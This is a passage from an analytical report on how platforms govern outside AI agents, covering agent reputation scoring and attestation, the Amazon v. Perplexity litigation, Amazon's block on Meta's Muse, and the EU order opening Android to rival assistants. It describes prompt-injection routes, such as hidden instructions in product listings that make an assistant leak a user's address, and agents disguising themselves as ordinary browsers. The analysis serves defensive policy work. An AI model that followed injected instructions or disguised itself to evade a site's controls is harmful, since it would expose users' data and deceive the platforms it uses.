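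A rival could also try to lower an agent's score. AWS's system penalises an agent when one of the agent's tool calls contains a known injection phrase. Someone could send the expenses agent emails containing such phrases, and if the agent quoted one while filing a complaint about the emails, it might lose its tier even if it never obeyed them.

### An update that changes a promoted agent

If the partner replaces the model behind its expenses agent, the agent's name and score stay the same. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly deal with replaced code.

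AWS tests every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools, and blocks the release if the agent makes a single unauthorised tool call under attack. This works for agents that a company deploys itself, but a partner that runs its agent on its own servers could skip the tests. Jiang and colleagues recommend that users stay on a fixed version of a skill until they choose to update it. Even a fixed version can become unsafe if a website it relies on changes.

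Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose checking what an agent is actually running. Their system has five layers:

- **Identity** checks that the request carries the agent's own signature.
- **Trust** checks that a recognised organisation issued the agent's certificate and that it is still valid.
- **Attestation** compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions.
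- **Policy** applies access rules to each tool call. One rule lets an outside organisation read records but not change them.
- **Accountability** keeps a signed log.

The tests covered 14 attacks on simulated agents that handled student records, using five language models. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43 to 84 per cent, while success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. The checks took around 174 microseconds per request.

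Attestation caught every swapped model, while the undefended system caught none. The replacement model did its job normally, so a score based on conduct would probably have missed it too. With attestation, the system also stopped 100 per cent of altered system prompts, up from 27 per cent. But it stopped prompt injection only about half the time, with or without its defences, because an agent can run exactly the approved software and still follow malicious instructions in a document.

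The headline figure should be read with some caution. Nguyen and Husain inferred some results from how the checks work instead of running them. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the rise was from 40 to 80 per cent. The agents used small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini, and the whole simulation ran in one process. The results come from this simulation, not from the released package, which can also check an outside caller's software. That check relies on a report from the caller's own computer, which could falsify the report if compromised.

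Nguyen and Husain also compared their system with Microsoft's toolkit, whose makers say they haven't yet published a test of how often attacks get past its enforcement.

Attestation doesn't show that an update is good, because the agent's own organisation approves each version. A platform could use attestation to decide when an old score no longer applies, for instance by moving an agent down a tier whenever its model changes. But partners might then delay useful updates, including security fixes, to protect their tier. The operator could reduce this risk by letting an agent keep its tier if the update passes a fresh set of tests.

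### An operator that scores its own products

AWS describes its scheme for companies that manage their own agents. If the office suite's operator used the scheme to rank partners' agents against its own assistant, the operator would have an interest in the result. AWS makes the score weights and tier thresholds adjustable, and whoever adjusts them can affect which agents get promoted.

Even fixed weights can favour the operator. Suppose the expenses agent and the assistant both score 90 for safety and 80 for accuracy, consistency and compliance, which gives each 70 points before efficiency is counted. The expenses agent runs on the partner's servers, and slow connections to the suite force it to retry, so it scores only 30 for efficiency and totals 74.5. The assistant scores 90 for efficiency and totals 83.5. Promotion to the trusted tier requires 76, so only the assistant moves up, and the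 operator controls part of the connection that lowered the expenses agent's score.

The assistant also comes with the suite, so it will usually build a record faster than any partner's agent. Cloudflare's model doesn't score agents, but whoever approves the task templates could still favour the assistant by approving its templates first.

Reid and colleagues' principle of treating the platform's agent as an ordinary participant would help, but if the operator alone calculates the scores, nobody else can check that it follows the principle. An outside auditor could recalculate the scores from the logs, and partners could see the separate scores behind their total, as in *AgentAudit*'s reports. *KYA*'s 20-point penalty for third-party agents at least appears in the score breakdown, so a partner can see and dispute it.

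## Amazon and other sites: rules for agents that arrive from outside

A platform can only put an agent in a tier if it knows the visitor is an agent, and a public website often can't tell. An AI agent that shops on Amazon for a customer can look almost exactly like the customer. Amazon has therefore relied heavily on a written rule requiring agents to identify themselves and leave when asked. Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users, didn't accept that rule, and the two companies have been in court over it since November 2025.

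### An agent inside the customer's session

Suppose an office manager asks Comet's assistant to reorder printer paper from Amazon. When she logged in, Amazon gave her browser a session cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends back with every request so she doesn't have to keep entering her password. The assistant works in the same browser, so Amazon receives the same cookie from the same network address.

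Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes an appeals court as saying that the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. By that description, Amazon receives traffic only from the manager's browser, as it would if she were clicking the buttons herself.

Each request also contains a user agent string, a line of text naming the browser. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon also said that the assistant's requests resembled ordinary browsing.

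A site can look for other signs of a machine, such as very fast clicking, or set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for computers. But an agent can slow down, and a customer who uses a screen reader may look like a machine. A filter strict enough to keep agents out therefore also turns away paying customers.

ServiceNow also treated outside callers as its customers' employees, but those callers were lying about who they were. Here the customer is genuine and did ask for the paper. The site can see U, the user's permissions in the formula for a chain of agents, but it can't detect that an agent is involved, so it can't apply the agent's own grant and ceiling.

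### Amazon's terms for agents

Amazon has separate agent rules for shoppers and sellers. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), the shoppers' contract, already had a section on agents in May 2025. It requires an agent to:

- put "Agent/" and its name in the user agent string of every request
- avoid imitating human typing or navigation, and leave CAPTCHAs unsolved
- answer truthfully if asked whether it is a person or a computer
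- respect any measure that blocks or limits agents
- stay away from any Amazon service if Amazon has asked it to

Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* extended similar rules to sellers. Their agents must identify themselves as automated, follow a new Agent Policy and stop on request. Sellers who replied to the notice asked what counted as an agent. One used software to collect new orders and return tracking numbers, and another used an outside service to claim reimbursements. The shoppers' contract defines an agent as any software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone, which could cover much ordinary automation.

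The name in the user agent string is weak evidence of an agent's identity, since a dishonest agent can leave out its name or copy the name of one that Amazon accepts.

The rule also gives builders little commercial reason to comply if they expect a refusal. Once an agent identifies itself, Amazon can block it with a simple access rule, and the contract lets Amazon do this at its sole discretion. Amazon's terms don't guarantee access to agents that identify themselves, while an agent that passes for Chrome can reach everything the customer can.

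Amazon also uses robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the automated visitors it doesn't want. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon added two of OpenAI's programs to the file, including the one ChatGPT uses to look things up for users. The file isn't legally binding, and a program can ignore it.

### From the complaint to the injunction

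According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents on its site about a year before the lawsuit. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. Amazon sent a formal demand in October 2025. Thubron, in *Amazon warns Perplexity with cease-and-desist over AI shopping agent*, quotes Perplexity's public reply, "Bullying is Not Innovation", which called the demand a threat to all internet users.

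Amazon sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, so the case depended on whose authorisation counted.

Perplexity argued that an agent inherits the permissions of the user who sends it. Amazon had a strong precedent against this in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. If the company keeps accessing the platform after a formal demand to stop, it violates the CFAA.

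Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*, she found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon". She barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data it had collected there.

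Like the permission formula, her reasoning requires permission from both the user and the platform. Perplexity's argument would require only the user's permission (U).

The injunction never took effect. Chesney paused it for a week so that Perplexity could ask the appeals court for a longer pause, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit had granted one.

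### The appeal ruling of August 2026

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the opinion at length. The judges reasoned in three steps:

1. The CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, and in law "person" includes a company.
2. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
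3. On the facts presented, the users accessed Amazon through their own computers, and Perplexity didn't.

This let the judges distinguish *Power Ventures* without overruling it. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have made ordinary people criminals for using agents. The California claim failed for much the same reasons.

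The ruling covers only access under these two laws, on the evidence then before the court. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for its assistant's actions. They also wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon's shoppers have agreed to those terms and accepted responsibility for all activity under their accounts, so the most obvious people to enforce the agent rules against are its own customers. Amazon can close a customer's account, but it would also lose that customer's business. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and hosts the blog where McCarthy writes, warns more broadly that if sites can create legal barriers simply by writing terms, people may break them by accident during ordinary browsing. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't support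 them.

He also points out that the ruling gives courts reason to examine how much a provider does for its users. Nobody has yet defined the point at which the provider, rather than the user, becomes the one acting. Where the servers are and who sends the requests could therefore matter a great deal, although neither makes a difference to the customer.

### The amended complaint

FindLaw (2026) reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

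Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. In the complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had cut some of the lawsuit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

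The reasoning of the August ruling may not apply to either set of claims. An employee who uses Amazon for Perplexity is not an ordinary customer, and if the assistant works differently on phones, its requests to Amazon may not come from the user's own computer. Amazon still has to prove these claims.

### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, on the evening of 20 September 2026, without waiting for the courts. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use.

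According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would visit the store, and that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details, that it scraped account data, and that it bypassed the personalised parts of the shopping pages. Meta had already said when it launched Muse that passwords and payment details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

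If Muse didn't identify itself, Amazon must have recognised it some other way. Amazon's block is architectural enforcement because it works without Meta's cooperation, but it works only while Amazon can recognise Muse. If Meta changed how Muse browses, Amazon might have to detect it again, although Amazon's terms forbid agents to evade a block.

### Security or advertising

Amazon has real security reasons to keep agents out. Ballard Spahr notes Amazon's complaint that Comet sends private account information to Perplexity's servers, where Amazon can't protect it. A shopping agent also reads product descriptions and reviews written by strangers, which could contain prompt injections. Agents also make mistakes. OpenAI's head of information security warned in 2025 that the agent in the company's browser might try to buy the wrong product, according to Thubron. Amazon would probably have to handle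 many of the resulting returns.

Agents can also burden a shop in ways that human customers rarely do. The Verge found in October 2026 that Muse could hold items on The RealReal, a site for second-hand designer goods, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart. The Paypers (2026) reports that The RealReal updated its bot controls afterwards.

The other explanation is that Amazon is protecting its advertising revenue. SiliconANGLE suggests that it could lose tens of billions of dollars if agents do the shopping. Perplexity said in a statement quoted by The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that agents "don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with".

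Amazon also has agents of its own. In May 2026, it put an assistant called Alexa for Shopping in its search bar, where it appears by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Another Amazon agent, Buy for Me, acts as an intermediary between consumers and other merchants' shops, according to the legal site Mondaq. Amazon objects to Perplexity taking a similar role in Amazon's store.

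Amazon compares agents like Muse to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That is a reasonable standard, but Amazon would have to meet it too. In reply to Amazon's March notice, one anonymous seller complained that Amazon shows other sites' products against the wishes of sellers and brands. The complaint is weak evidence, but it is right to ask whether Amazon respects other businesses' decisions not to take part.

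Both explanations are probably true. The complaint about login details concerns security, while the complaint about personalised pages is mostly commercial. If Amazon published its conditions for admitting outside agents, a builder could meet the security conditions and see whether Amazon still refused, which would help show how much each explanation matters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said only that he expects to work with outside agents over time. The shoppers' contract sets rules for agents, but Amazon can still exclude an agent that follows all of them.

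### How other sites treat agents

Other large sites have made different choices, which The Paypers compares:

| Site | Access for outside agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks browsing and shopping |
| eBay | Permits search and some assisted navigation; bans orders placed without human review |
| Target | Allows browsing in some cases and blocks it in others |
| Shopify | Has opened a catalogue of one billion listings to agents that buy for shoppers |

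The entry for Amazon describes its policy. The case of Comet shows that this policy is hard to apply to an agent in the customer's own browser.

eBay separates reading from buying, as a tier would. But its user agreement didn't make clear to users what its systems would actually block. One person had used Muse for several weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale, until the agent reported that eBay had blocked it. When The Verge tried similar searches in November 2026, access was inconsistent, and Muse sometimes sent people to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. A block meant to protect customers can therefore send them somewhere less safe.

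An eBay spokesperson said the company had no blanket ban but blocked unauthorised scraping, including the collection of data to train models. She didn't explain why Muse had lost access. eBay is talking to possible partners about letting agents bring new customers to its listings, so its rules may change.

Shopify's business helps explain its openness. Shopify provides the software behind other companies' shops, so it benefits from a sale whether a person or an agent finds the product. Amazon earns money both from sales and from the ads people see while looking for a product.

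### Signed requests

A digital signature would fix the weakest part of Amazon's rule, the name an agent gives itself. The agent's builder creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. For each request, the builder's software uses the secret key to sign the destination and the time. The site checks the signature with the published key and rejects any signature that is old or doesn't match. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

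The site can then attach access rules to a name it has verified. For example, it could let any signed agent read listings at a moderate rate, let reviewed agents hold up to five items in a cart for ten minutes, and let only partners' agents place orders. The cart limit would have prevented the trouble at The RealReal. If an agent misbehaved, the site could block it without guessing which visitors were agents.

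A thief with the secret key could still pass for the agent, as happened with Drift's tokens. The signature also doesn't show what the customer asked for, so the site needs separate evidence of her permission.

An agent can also leave the signature out, which is a bigger problem. If the assistant in the office manager's browser doesn't sign its requests, the site treats it as an ordinary customer again and gives it more access than an agent that signs. Signing therefore has to be worthwhile. A site could offer signed agents fewer CAPTCHAs and cleaner product data, but it would have to admit at least some agents that compete with its own.

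A site can also protect an important step without detecting agents. Amazon could ask every customer to approve each order in a phone app that the browser can't control. No agent could then buy anything alone, whether it had signed its requests or passed for a person. But customers who have never used an agent would also have to do the extra work, and shops have spent years removing steps like this from the checkout.

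### Partner interfaces and who decides

A partner interface is a separate way to access the site, where an agent logs in with its own credential and uses product data and ordering tools made for software. The customer can approve the connection once, and the site can limit what it covers. The interface is also more reliable for the agent, which doesn't have to find buttons that have moved.

Some limits then apply automatically. The interface might offer no way to see a customer's past orders, or it might cap the price of a purchase. But the interface enforces a tier only for the agents that use it. As at ServiceNow, it gives little protection while agents can get in another way. A shop can't close its website to people, so it still needs some protection against agents that use the website instead.

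Several companies can decide which agents qualify, as Mondaq explains. The shop can refuse agents altogether or require its own checkout. The company behind the assistant can choose which shops appear in it. OpenAI, for example, accepts product data for ChatGPT only from approved partners and can remove a product or ban a seller. The payment networks Visa and Mastercard are also building conditions for agents into the credentials used to pay. A network can enforce its limits by refusing the payment, though it may not detect an agent that uses the card already saved in the customer's account.

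AI companies fear that sites will shut out their agents, and shops have as much reason to fear that agents will come between them and their customers. Mondaq describes a consumer who tells an agent to find the lowest price for her weekly groceries. The agent compares several shops, chooses the products and pays. The winning shop receives an order but has no chance to present its goods or build a relationship with her. If most people bought groceries this way, whoever ran the agent would have much of the power that Amazon now has over its sellers.

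A shop that runs its own agent has a conflict of interest when it decides whether to admit a rival's, just as an operator does when it scores its own products. The shop could reduce the conflict by publishing its conditions, such as signed requests, safe storage of passwords and a customer's approval for each purchase, and applying them to its own agent where relevant. An independent body could also certify agents for many shops at once. This would spare small developers from negotiating with each shop, although the fees and the wait for approval could favour large companies such as Meta. The European Union has itself started to set some conditions of access for phones.

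## Android in the EU: equal access for rival assistants

Amazon can refuse a rival's shopping agent even if the agent follows all of Amazon's rules. Google has less freedom with Android phones in the European Union. In July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered Google to give other companies' AI assistants the same access to Android's features as its own assistant, Gemini. Google may still reserve five sensitive features for certified assistants.

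The order targets self-preferencing, where an operator favours its own products on a platform that rivals depend on. But the features that make an assistant useful are mostly the ones that could do the most damage if someone misused them, so any rule about which assistants get them affects both security and competition.

### What only Gemini could do

If someone's partner messages her to ask for her flight number, Gemini can find it in her email app and show it on the screen before she asks for it. An assistant she has installed from another company can't do this, because Android doesn't give it the access it needs.

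The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a Q&A on the decision, lists several parts of Android that Google kept for its own services. AppSearch lets an assistant search data from many apps in one place. App Functions lets apps offer ready-made tasks, such as sending a message or creating a note. Computer Control opens an app in a separate virtual window and operates it as a person would. Google also kept the always-on wake phrase for itself, so users could say "Hey Google" at any time but couldn't call a rival assistant that way.

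Android's permissions enforce this difference. Users can let any app use the camera or microphone, but Android reserves some other permissions for software that came with the phone or carries the operating system's signature. Users can't grant these to apps they download. The Commission describes the features Google reserved but doesn't list the individual permissions.

Google in effect sorted assistants by who built them. In the permission formula for a chain of agents, the ceiling (T) for a rival's assistant excluded these powers, so the assistant couldn't use them even if the user had them herself (U) and wanted to grant them (G).

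### The duty and the decision

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law for "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach their customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to its operating system's features, and that access must be as effective as what its own services get. *All for one and one for none*, a post on the competition blog of legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, notes that the duty also applies to Apple's iOS and iPadOS and to Microsoft's Windows. Microsoft could therefore face similar questions about Copilot.

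As an exception, the article lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant and other features, provided it justifies them. Much of the dispute over Android concerns how far this exception goes.

The European Commission designated Android under the DMA in September 2023, and Google has had to comply since March 2024. In January 2026 the Commission opened specification proceedings, which set out in detail what a gatekeeper must do. The Commission published draft measures in April and adopted the final decision on 16 July (European Commission, 2026).

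The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that such proceedings don't decide whether a company has broken the law, so they can't lead to a fine. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026), a technology blog post from June, was therefore wrong to describe the matter as a ruling that Google had violated the DMA.

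The decision is still binding. The maximum fine for breaking the DMA is 10 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue, or 20 per cent for repeated violations, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), an article by a London law firm, reports that the Commission fined Google €890 million the same month in two other DMA cases, one about self-preferencing in Google Search.

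### Eleven features in four groups

The Commission groups the features by what an assistant needs: a way for the user to start it, knowledge of their situation, the ability to act, and enough computing resources. The last column of the table shows where Google may require a certificate.

| Group | Feature | What a rival's assistant can do with it | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open over whatever is on the screen | No |
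| Invocation | Always-on hotword | Respond to its own wake phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to app data | Search data that apps have stored on the phone and agreed to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen, location and other signals to make suggestions unprompted | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
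| Actions | Structured integration | Carry out tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate other apps in a virtual window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings, such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Models already on the phone | Use them, including Google's Gemini Nano, on equal terms | No |
| Resources | The rival's own models | Install and run them under the same conditions as Google's | No |
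| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on the legal publisher's blog, counts thirteen features in the April draft and twelve in the final decision. The difference from the Commission's eleven seems to be mostly in the labels. *Keeping the Gate* lists access to Google's own services separately, while the Commission includes Gmail, Calendar and other Google apps under structured integration. It also marks proactive suggestions as dropped, but the Commission now describes them under context-aware intelligence.

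Google has to provide all of this for free, including on Android phones from other manufacturers. The features must work as well for rivals as for Google's own services. Google can't make a rival's users go through needlessly awkward settings or extra steps, or require them to make the rival their default assistant first. When Google adds a function to one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services.

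Without such rules, an operator could formally open a feature to rivals and still favour its own agent. For example, if users had to find an obscure settings page before a rival's wake phrase would work, most would probably keep saying "Hey Google".

Equal access doesn't remove all of Gemini's advantages. Manufacturers may still choose which assistant to preinstall or make the default, and may sell that position. The order also doesn't require new hardware, so a phone without the chip for voice activation won't get that feature.

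Google has to deliver the features in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The draft had set deadlines in early 2027. Google has until Android 19, due by 1 August 2028, to make Android listen for several assistants' wake phrases at once. A user could then call one assistant for driving directions and another for recipes.

The final decision also gives Google more choice over how to build the features. According to Wolters Kluwer, the draft required Google to create or open a programming interface where developers could register a sound model, which lets the phone recognise a wake phrase. The final version requires only that developers be able to register one. For AI models that run on the phone, the draft required the same privileged interfaces that Google's own software uses, or equivalent ones. The final version requires the same functions but exempts any that only internal components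 of the operating system can use.

The looser wording lets Google choose a safer technical design if it finds one. But it also makes compliance harder for outsiders to test, because they have to compare the promised outcome with what Gemini gets instead of testing a published interface. The exemption also gives Google a reason to classify more of Android as internal.

### Certification for five features

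An assistant without a certificate is guaranteed only six of the eleven features, and those six don't let it search the user's apps or act in them. The headline of an early report, Android Authority's *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026), therefore slightly overstated the access.

For the other five, Google may set conditions on privacy, security and integrity. They must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google may not add commercial requirements, which would presumably rule out a demand for a share of the rival's revenue. Wolters Kluwer quotes several of the conditions that the decision allows. They fall into three kinds:

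- The assistant has to be capable enough. One condition is that it has "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it work out and act on what the user wants.
- The assistant has to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Prompt injection is presumably one of these.
- The developer has to keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for checking how well its assistant resists them.

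The Commission says that independent third parties, along with Google, will certify assistants. Wolters Kluwer's account of the decision suggests that the third parties won't be entirely independent, because Google approves them. Google can also revoke certificates, and it appoints the body that hears appeals against these decisions.

Whoever assesses an application must finish within four weeks of receiving it. Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the five features if Google has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause serious and immediate harm to users. Services that don't use AI can apply for the same features through a separate process.

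The programme's timetable is:

- 1 February 2027: Google publishes draft terms, on which the Commission and other companies can comment.
- 1 May 2027: Google publishes the final terms and starts to accept applications.
- 1 August 2027: the features themselves have to be ready.

The choice of restricted features is a little odd. Google may demand a certificate from an assistant that turns off Bluetooth, but not from one that receives a live stream from the microphone, camera and screen. This may be because Android already lets ordinary apps ask the user for access to the camera and microphone. The stream is still more sensitive, since a recording of a private conversation can do lasting harm and a wrong Bluetooth setting usually can't. Google could leave harmless settings open to everyone, since it doesn't have to require a certificate for every restricted feature.

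### A rival asks to operate other apps

Suppose a small Danish company has an assistant that can do the weekly shopping. To do this on Android, it needs screen automation, the feature behind Computer Control. The company's route to its first customer might look like this:

1. In February 2027, the company reads Google's draft terms. It objects to a condition that it thinks only a large company could meet.
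2. On 1 May it applies, with evidence about the assistant's abilities, its resistance to attacks and the company's security procedures.
3. By 29 May it has an answer. If the answer is no, the company can appeal, or fix the problem and apply again.
4. In August, a customer with Android 18 installs the assistant and agrees that it may operate other apps.
5. She asks it to order what is on her shopping list. Android opens the list in a virtual window that she doesn't have to watch. The assistant reads it, opens the supermarket's app in the same way and adds each item, while she reads the news.

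If the company applied on the first day and resubmitted immediately after each refusal, it could go through three full assessments before 1 August. An appeal might take longer, and a month's delay is harder on a company with one product than on Google.

In the permission formula, the certificate raises the assistant's ceiling (T), and the customer's consent supplies its grant (G). Screen automation requires both. If Android itself checks for the certificate before opening the virtual window, enforcement is architectural, and an uncertified assistant can't gain access by persuading the customer to consent.

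Neither step limits the assistant much once it is inside an app. A product description in the supermarket's app might contain a hidden instruction to open the customer's messages and send her address to a stranger. The certificate shows that someone judged the assistant resistant enough to such attacks, but laboratory tests have found that even well-trained models sometimes follow hidden instructions.

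Android could reduce the damage by letting the virtual window open only the apps that the task needs, and by making the user confirm payments and messages on a screen that the assistant can't control. The attack would then fail even if the assistant was fooled. These limits would work equally well for Gemini and for a product from an unknown company, so Google would have less reason to consider who built the assistant. However, the user would have to name the apps or approve them during the task, which is the kind of work she wanted to avoid by handing over the shopping. No assistant would gain an advantage if they all had the same prompts.

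The supermarket may also want a say in what the assistant does in its app. With structured integration, the app's developer and the user both choose which tasks to make available. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. The decision binds Google but doesn't oblige the supermarket to accept the assistant, so the supermarket could still forbid agents in its terms, as Amazon did. However, it might have trouble detecting them, because screen automation imitates a human user.

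### Security and the case for access

The economic argument for opening Android starts from the fact that most people carry one phone, so they compare other assistants with Gemini on that phone. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economics think tank, argued shortly before the decision that rivals therefore need access equivalent to the gatekeeper's own. Otherwise, it argued, the market could tip, with one assistant pulling so far ahead that others couldn't catch up. The Commission makes a similar case and points out that about 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU have Android devices.

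Preinstallation alone would give Gemini an advantage, and reserved features add another that a rival can't overcome by being better. An assistant that reasons better than Gemini but can't open the email app will lose to it at most everyday tasks. Wolters Kluwer describes the four groups of features as a loop, in which a gap at any stage makes fair competition unrealistic.

Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, said in a statement carried by the Hindustan Times that the order would "weaken vital security protections on Android". Google also maintains that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Many Android features are open, but the Commission's complaint is about the ones that Google reserved for itself.

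The security concern is serious because each assistant with these powers gives an attacker another program to take over or mislead, and a weakness in one is enough. But the user chooses how many to install, and each still needs her consent. Google's concern is strongest for screen automation and central access to app data, which reach into many apps at once, and much weaker for the home button. The decision broadly follows this distinction, so Google would need to show why certification isn't enough protection for the five restricted features.

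Google could also comply by removing features from Gemini. Daring Fireball argued in June, before the final decision, that this would be the easiest solution because the Commission can only require Google to give rivals the access its own assistant has. The blog also claimed that Apple was leaving its new AI version of Siri out of iOS 27 in the EU because it expected the Commission to object. If operators respond this way, European users will have equal access to less capable assistants.

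Withdrawal would hurt Google, however, because it would weaken Gemini on most phones in the EU, and manufacturers who advertise its features would complain. Google seems more likely to hold back some new features in Europe than to remove ones people already use. The rule that rivals must get new functions as soon as Google's services do gives it a reason to hold them back, because Google doesn't have to share a function that Gemini doesn't have there.

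### The Apple decision on trust

The Commission had taken a stricter line with Apple in March 2025, when it specified how Apple must open iOS to other companies' connected devices, such as watches and headphones. Wolters Kluwer quotes several passages from the decision that are hard to reconcile with a certification programme.

The Commission wrote that Apple could not justify a restriction merely because outsiders are not Apple and so "cannot be trusted". It called trust a subjective assessment that only the gatekeeper controls and nobody else can verify. It also said that the gatekeeper can't have the discretion to decide which companies benefit from Article 6(7). According to the Commission, the EU's legislators had considered letting gatekeepers restrict access to protect cybersecurity or users' data, but had rejected this in favour of "integrity only".

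For Android, the Commission allows conditions on "privacy, security and integrity". Wolters Kluwer calls the change a blatant contradiction and considers two explanations. The Commission may think that Google can run the screening without causing friction, which Wolters Kluwer finds less likely, or that AI agents pose a different kind of risk from connected devices.

The second explanation makes sense because integrity and security are different. A misled assistant can send a user's private messages to a thief without changing anything in Android, so the theft leaves the operating system's integrity intact. On the narrow reading in the Apple decision, Google could hardly screen assistants for prompt injection, although this is probably the main danger. Headphones rarely cause this problem because they don't read strangers' messages and then act on them in other apps.

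Other EU laws cover some of that danger. The GDPR, which protects personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, apply to every assistant whether or not Google certifies it. A defender of the Apple decision could say that regulators should enforce those laws and that Google shouldn't be a second regulator of its own competitors. But a regulator usually acts after someone has lost data, while Google can check an assistant before anyone installs it.

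The contradiction is also smaller than it looks on trust. The Apple decision ruled out distrusting companies merely because they are outsiders. A test that any company can take and pass is different, provided it measures the assistant and not the company's reputation. Two of the three kinds of condition at least concern the assistant itself, but the third, on the developer's procedures, comes closer to what the Commission had rejected, as Wolters Kluwer points out. The passage on discretion remains a problem for all three, since Google draws up the detailed terms.

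### Vague conditions and Google's discretion

Wolters Kluwer's main objection is that nobody can measure conditions such as "adequately hardened". If Android required a particular permission, the Commission could check in minutes whether a rival had it. To check whether Google has applied "adequately" fairly, the Commission has to review Google's judgements one by one, which is slower and less consistent. Google has an interest in how those judgements come out, because the five restricted features are close to the ones that matter most for competition.

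A precise condition can miss new attacks that a vague one could cover. If Google required assistants to resist 95 per cent of a published set of attacks, for example, anyone could check the result, but developers would train their assistants on that set and attackers would write new messages that weren't in it. As a reasonable compromise, the certifying bodies could keep their test attacks secret, change them often and publish every assistant's score with the pass mark. Google would still help set the standard but couldn't easily apply a harsher one to a strong competitor.

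The condition on reasoning is harder to defend, since it isn't really about security. A simple assistant that only changes settings for people who can't use a touchscreen might fail this condition, even though it is safer than one that can do anything. It might not fit the separate process for services without AI either. An assistant that asks for confirmation at every step could also seem less able to act "autonomously", and Google shouldn't penalise it for that.

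Suspension is Google's most immediate power over a rival. Google has good reason to want this power, because an assistant that leaks users' messages can do a lot of harm in the days a hearing would take. Salesforce also cut off Drift, but the two weren't competing for the same place on a user's phone.

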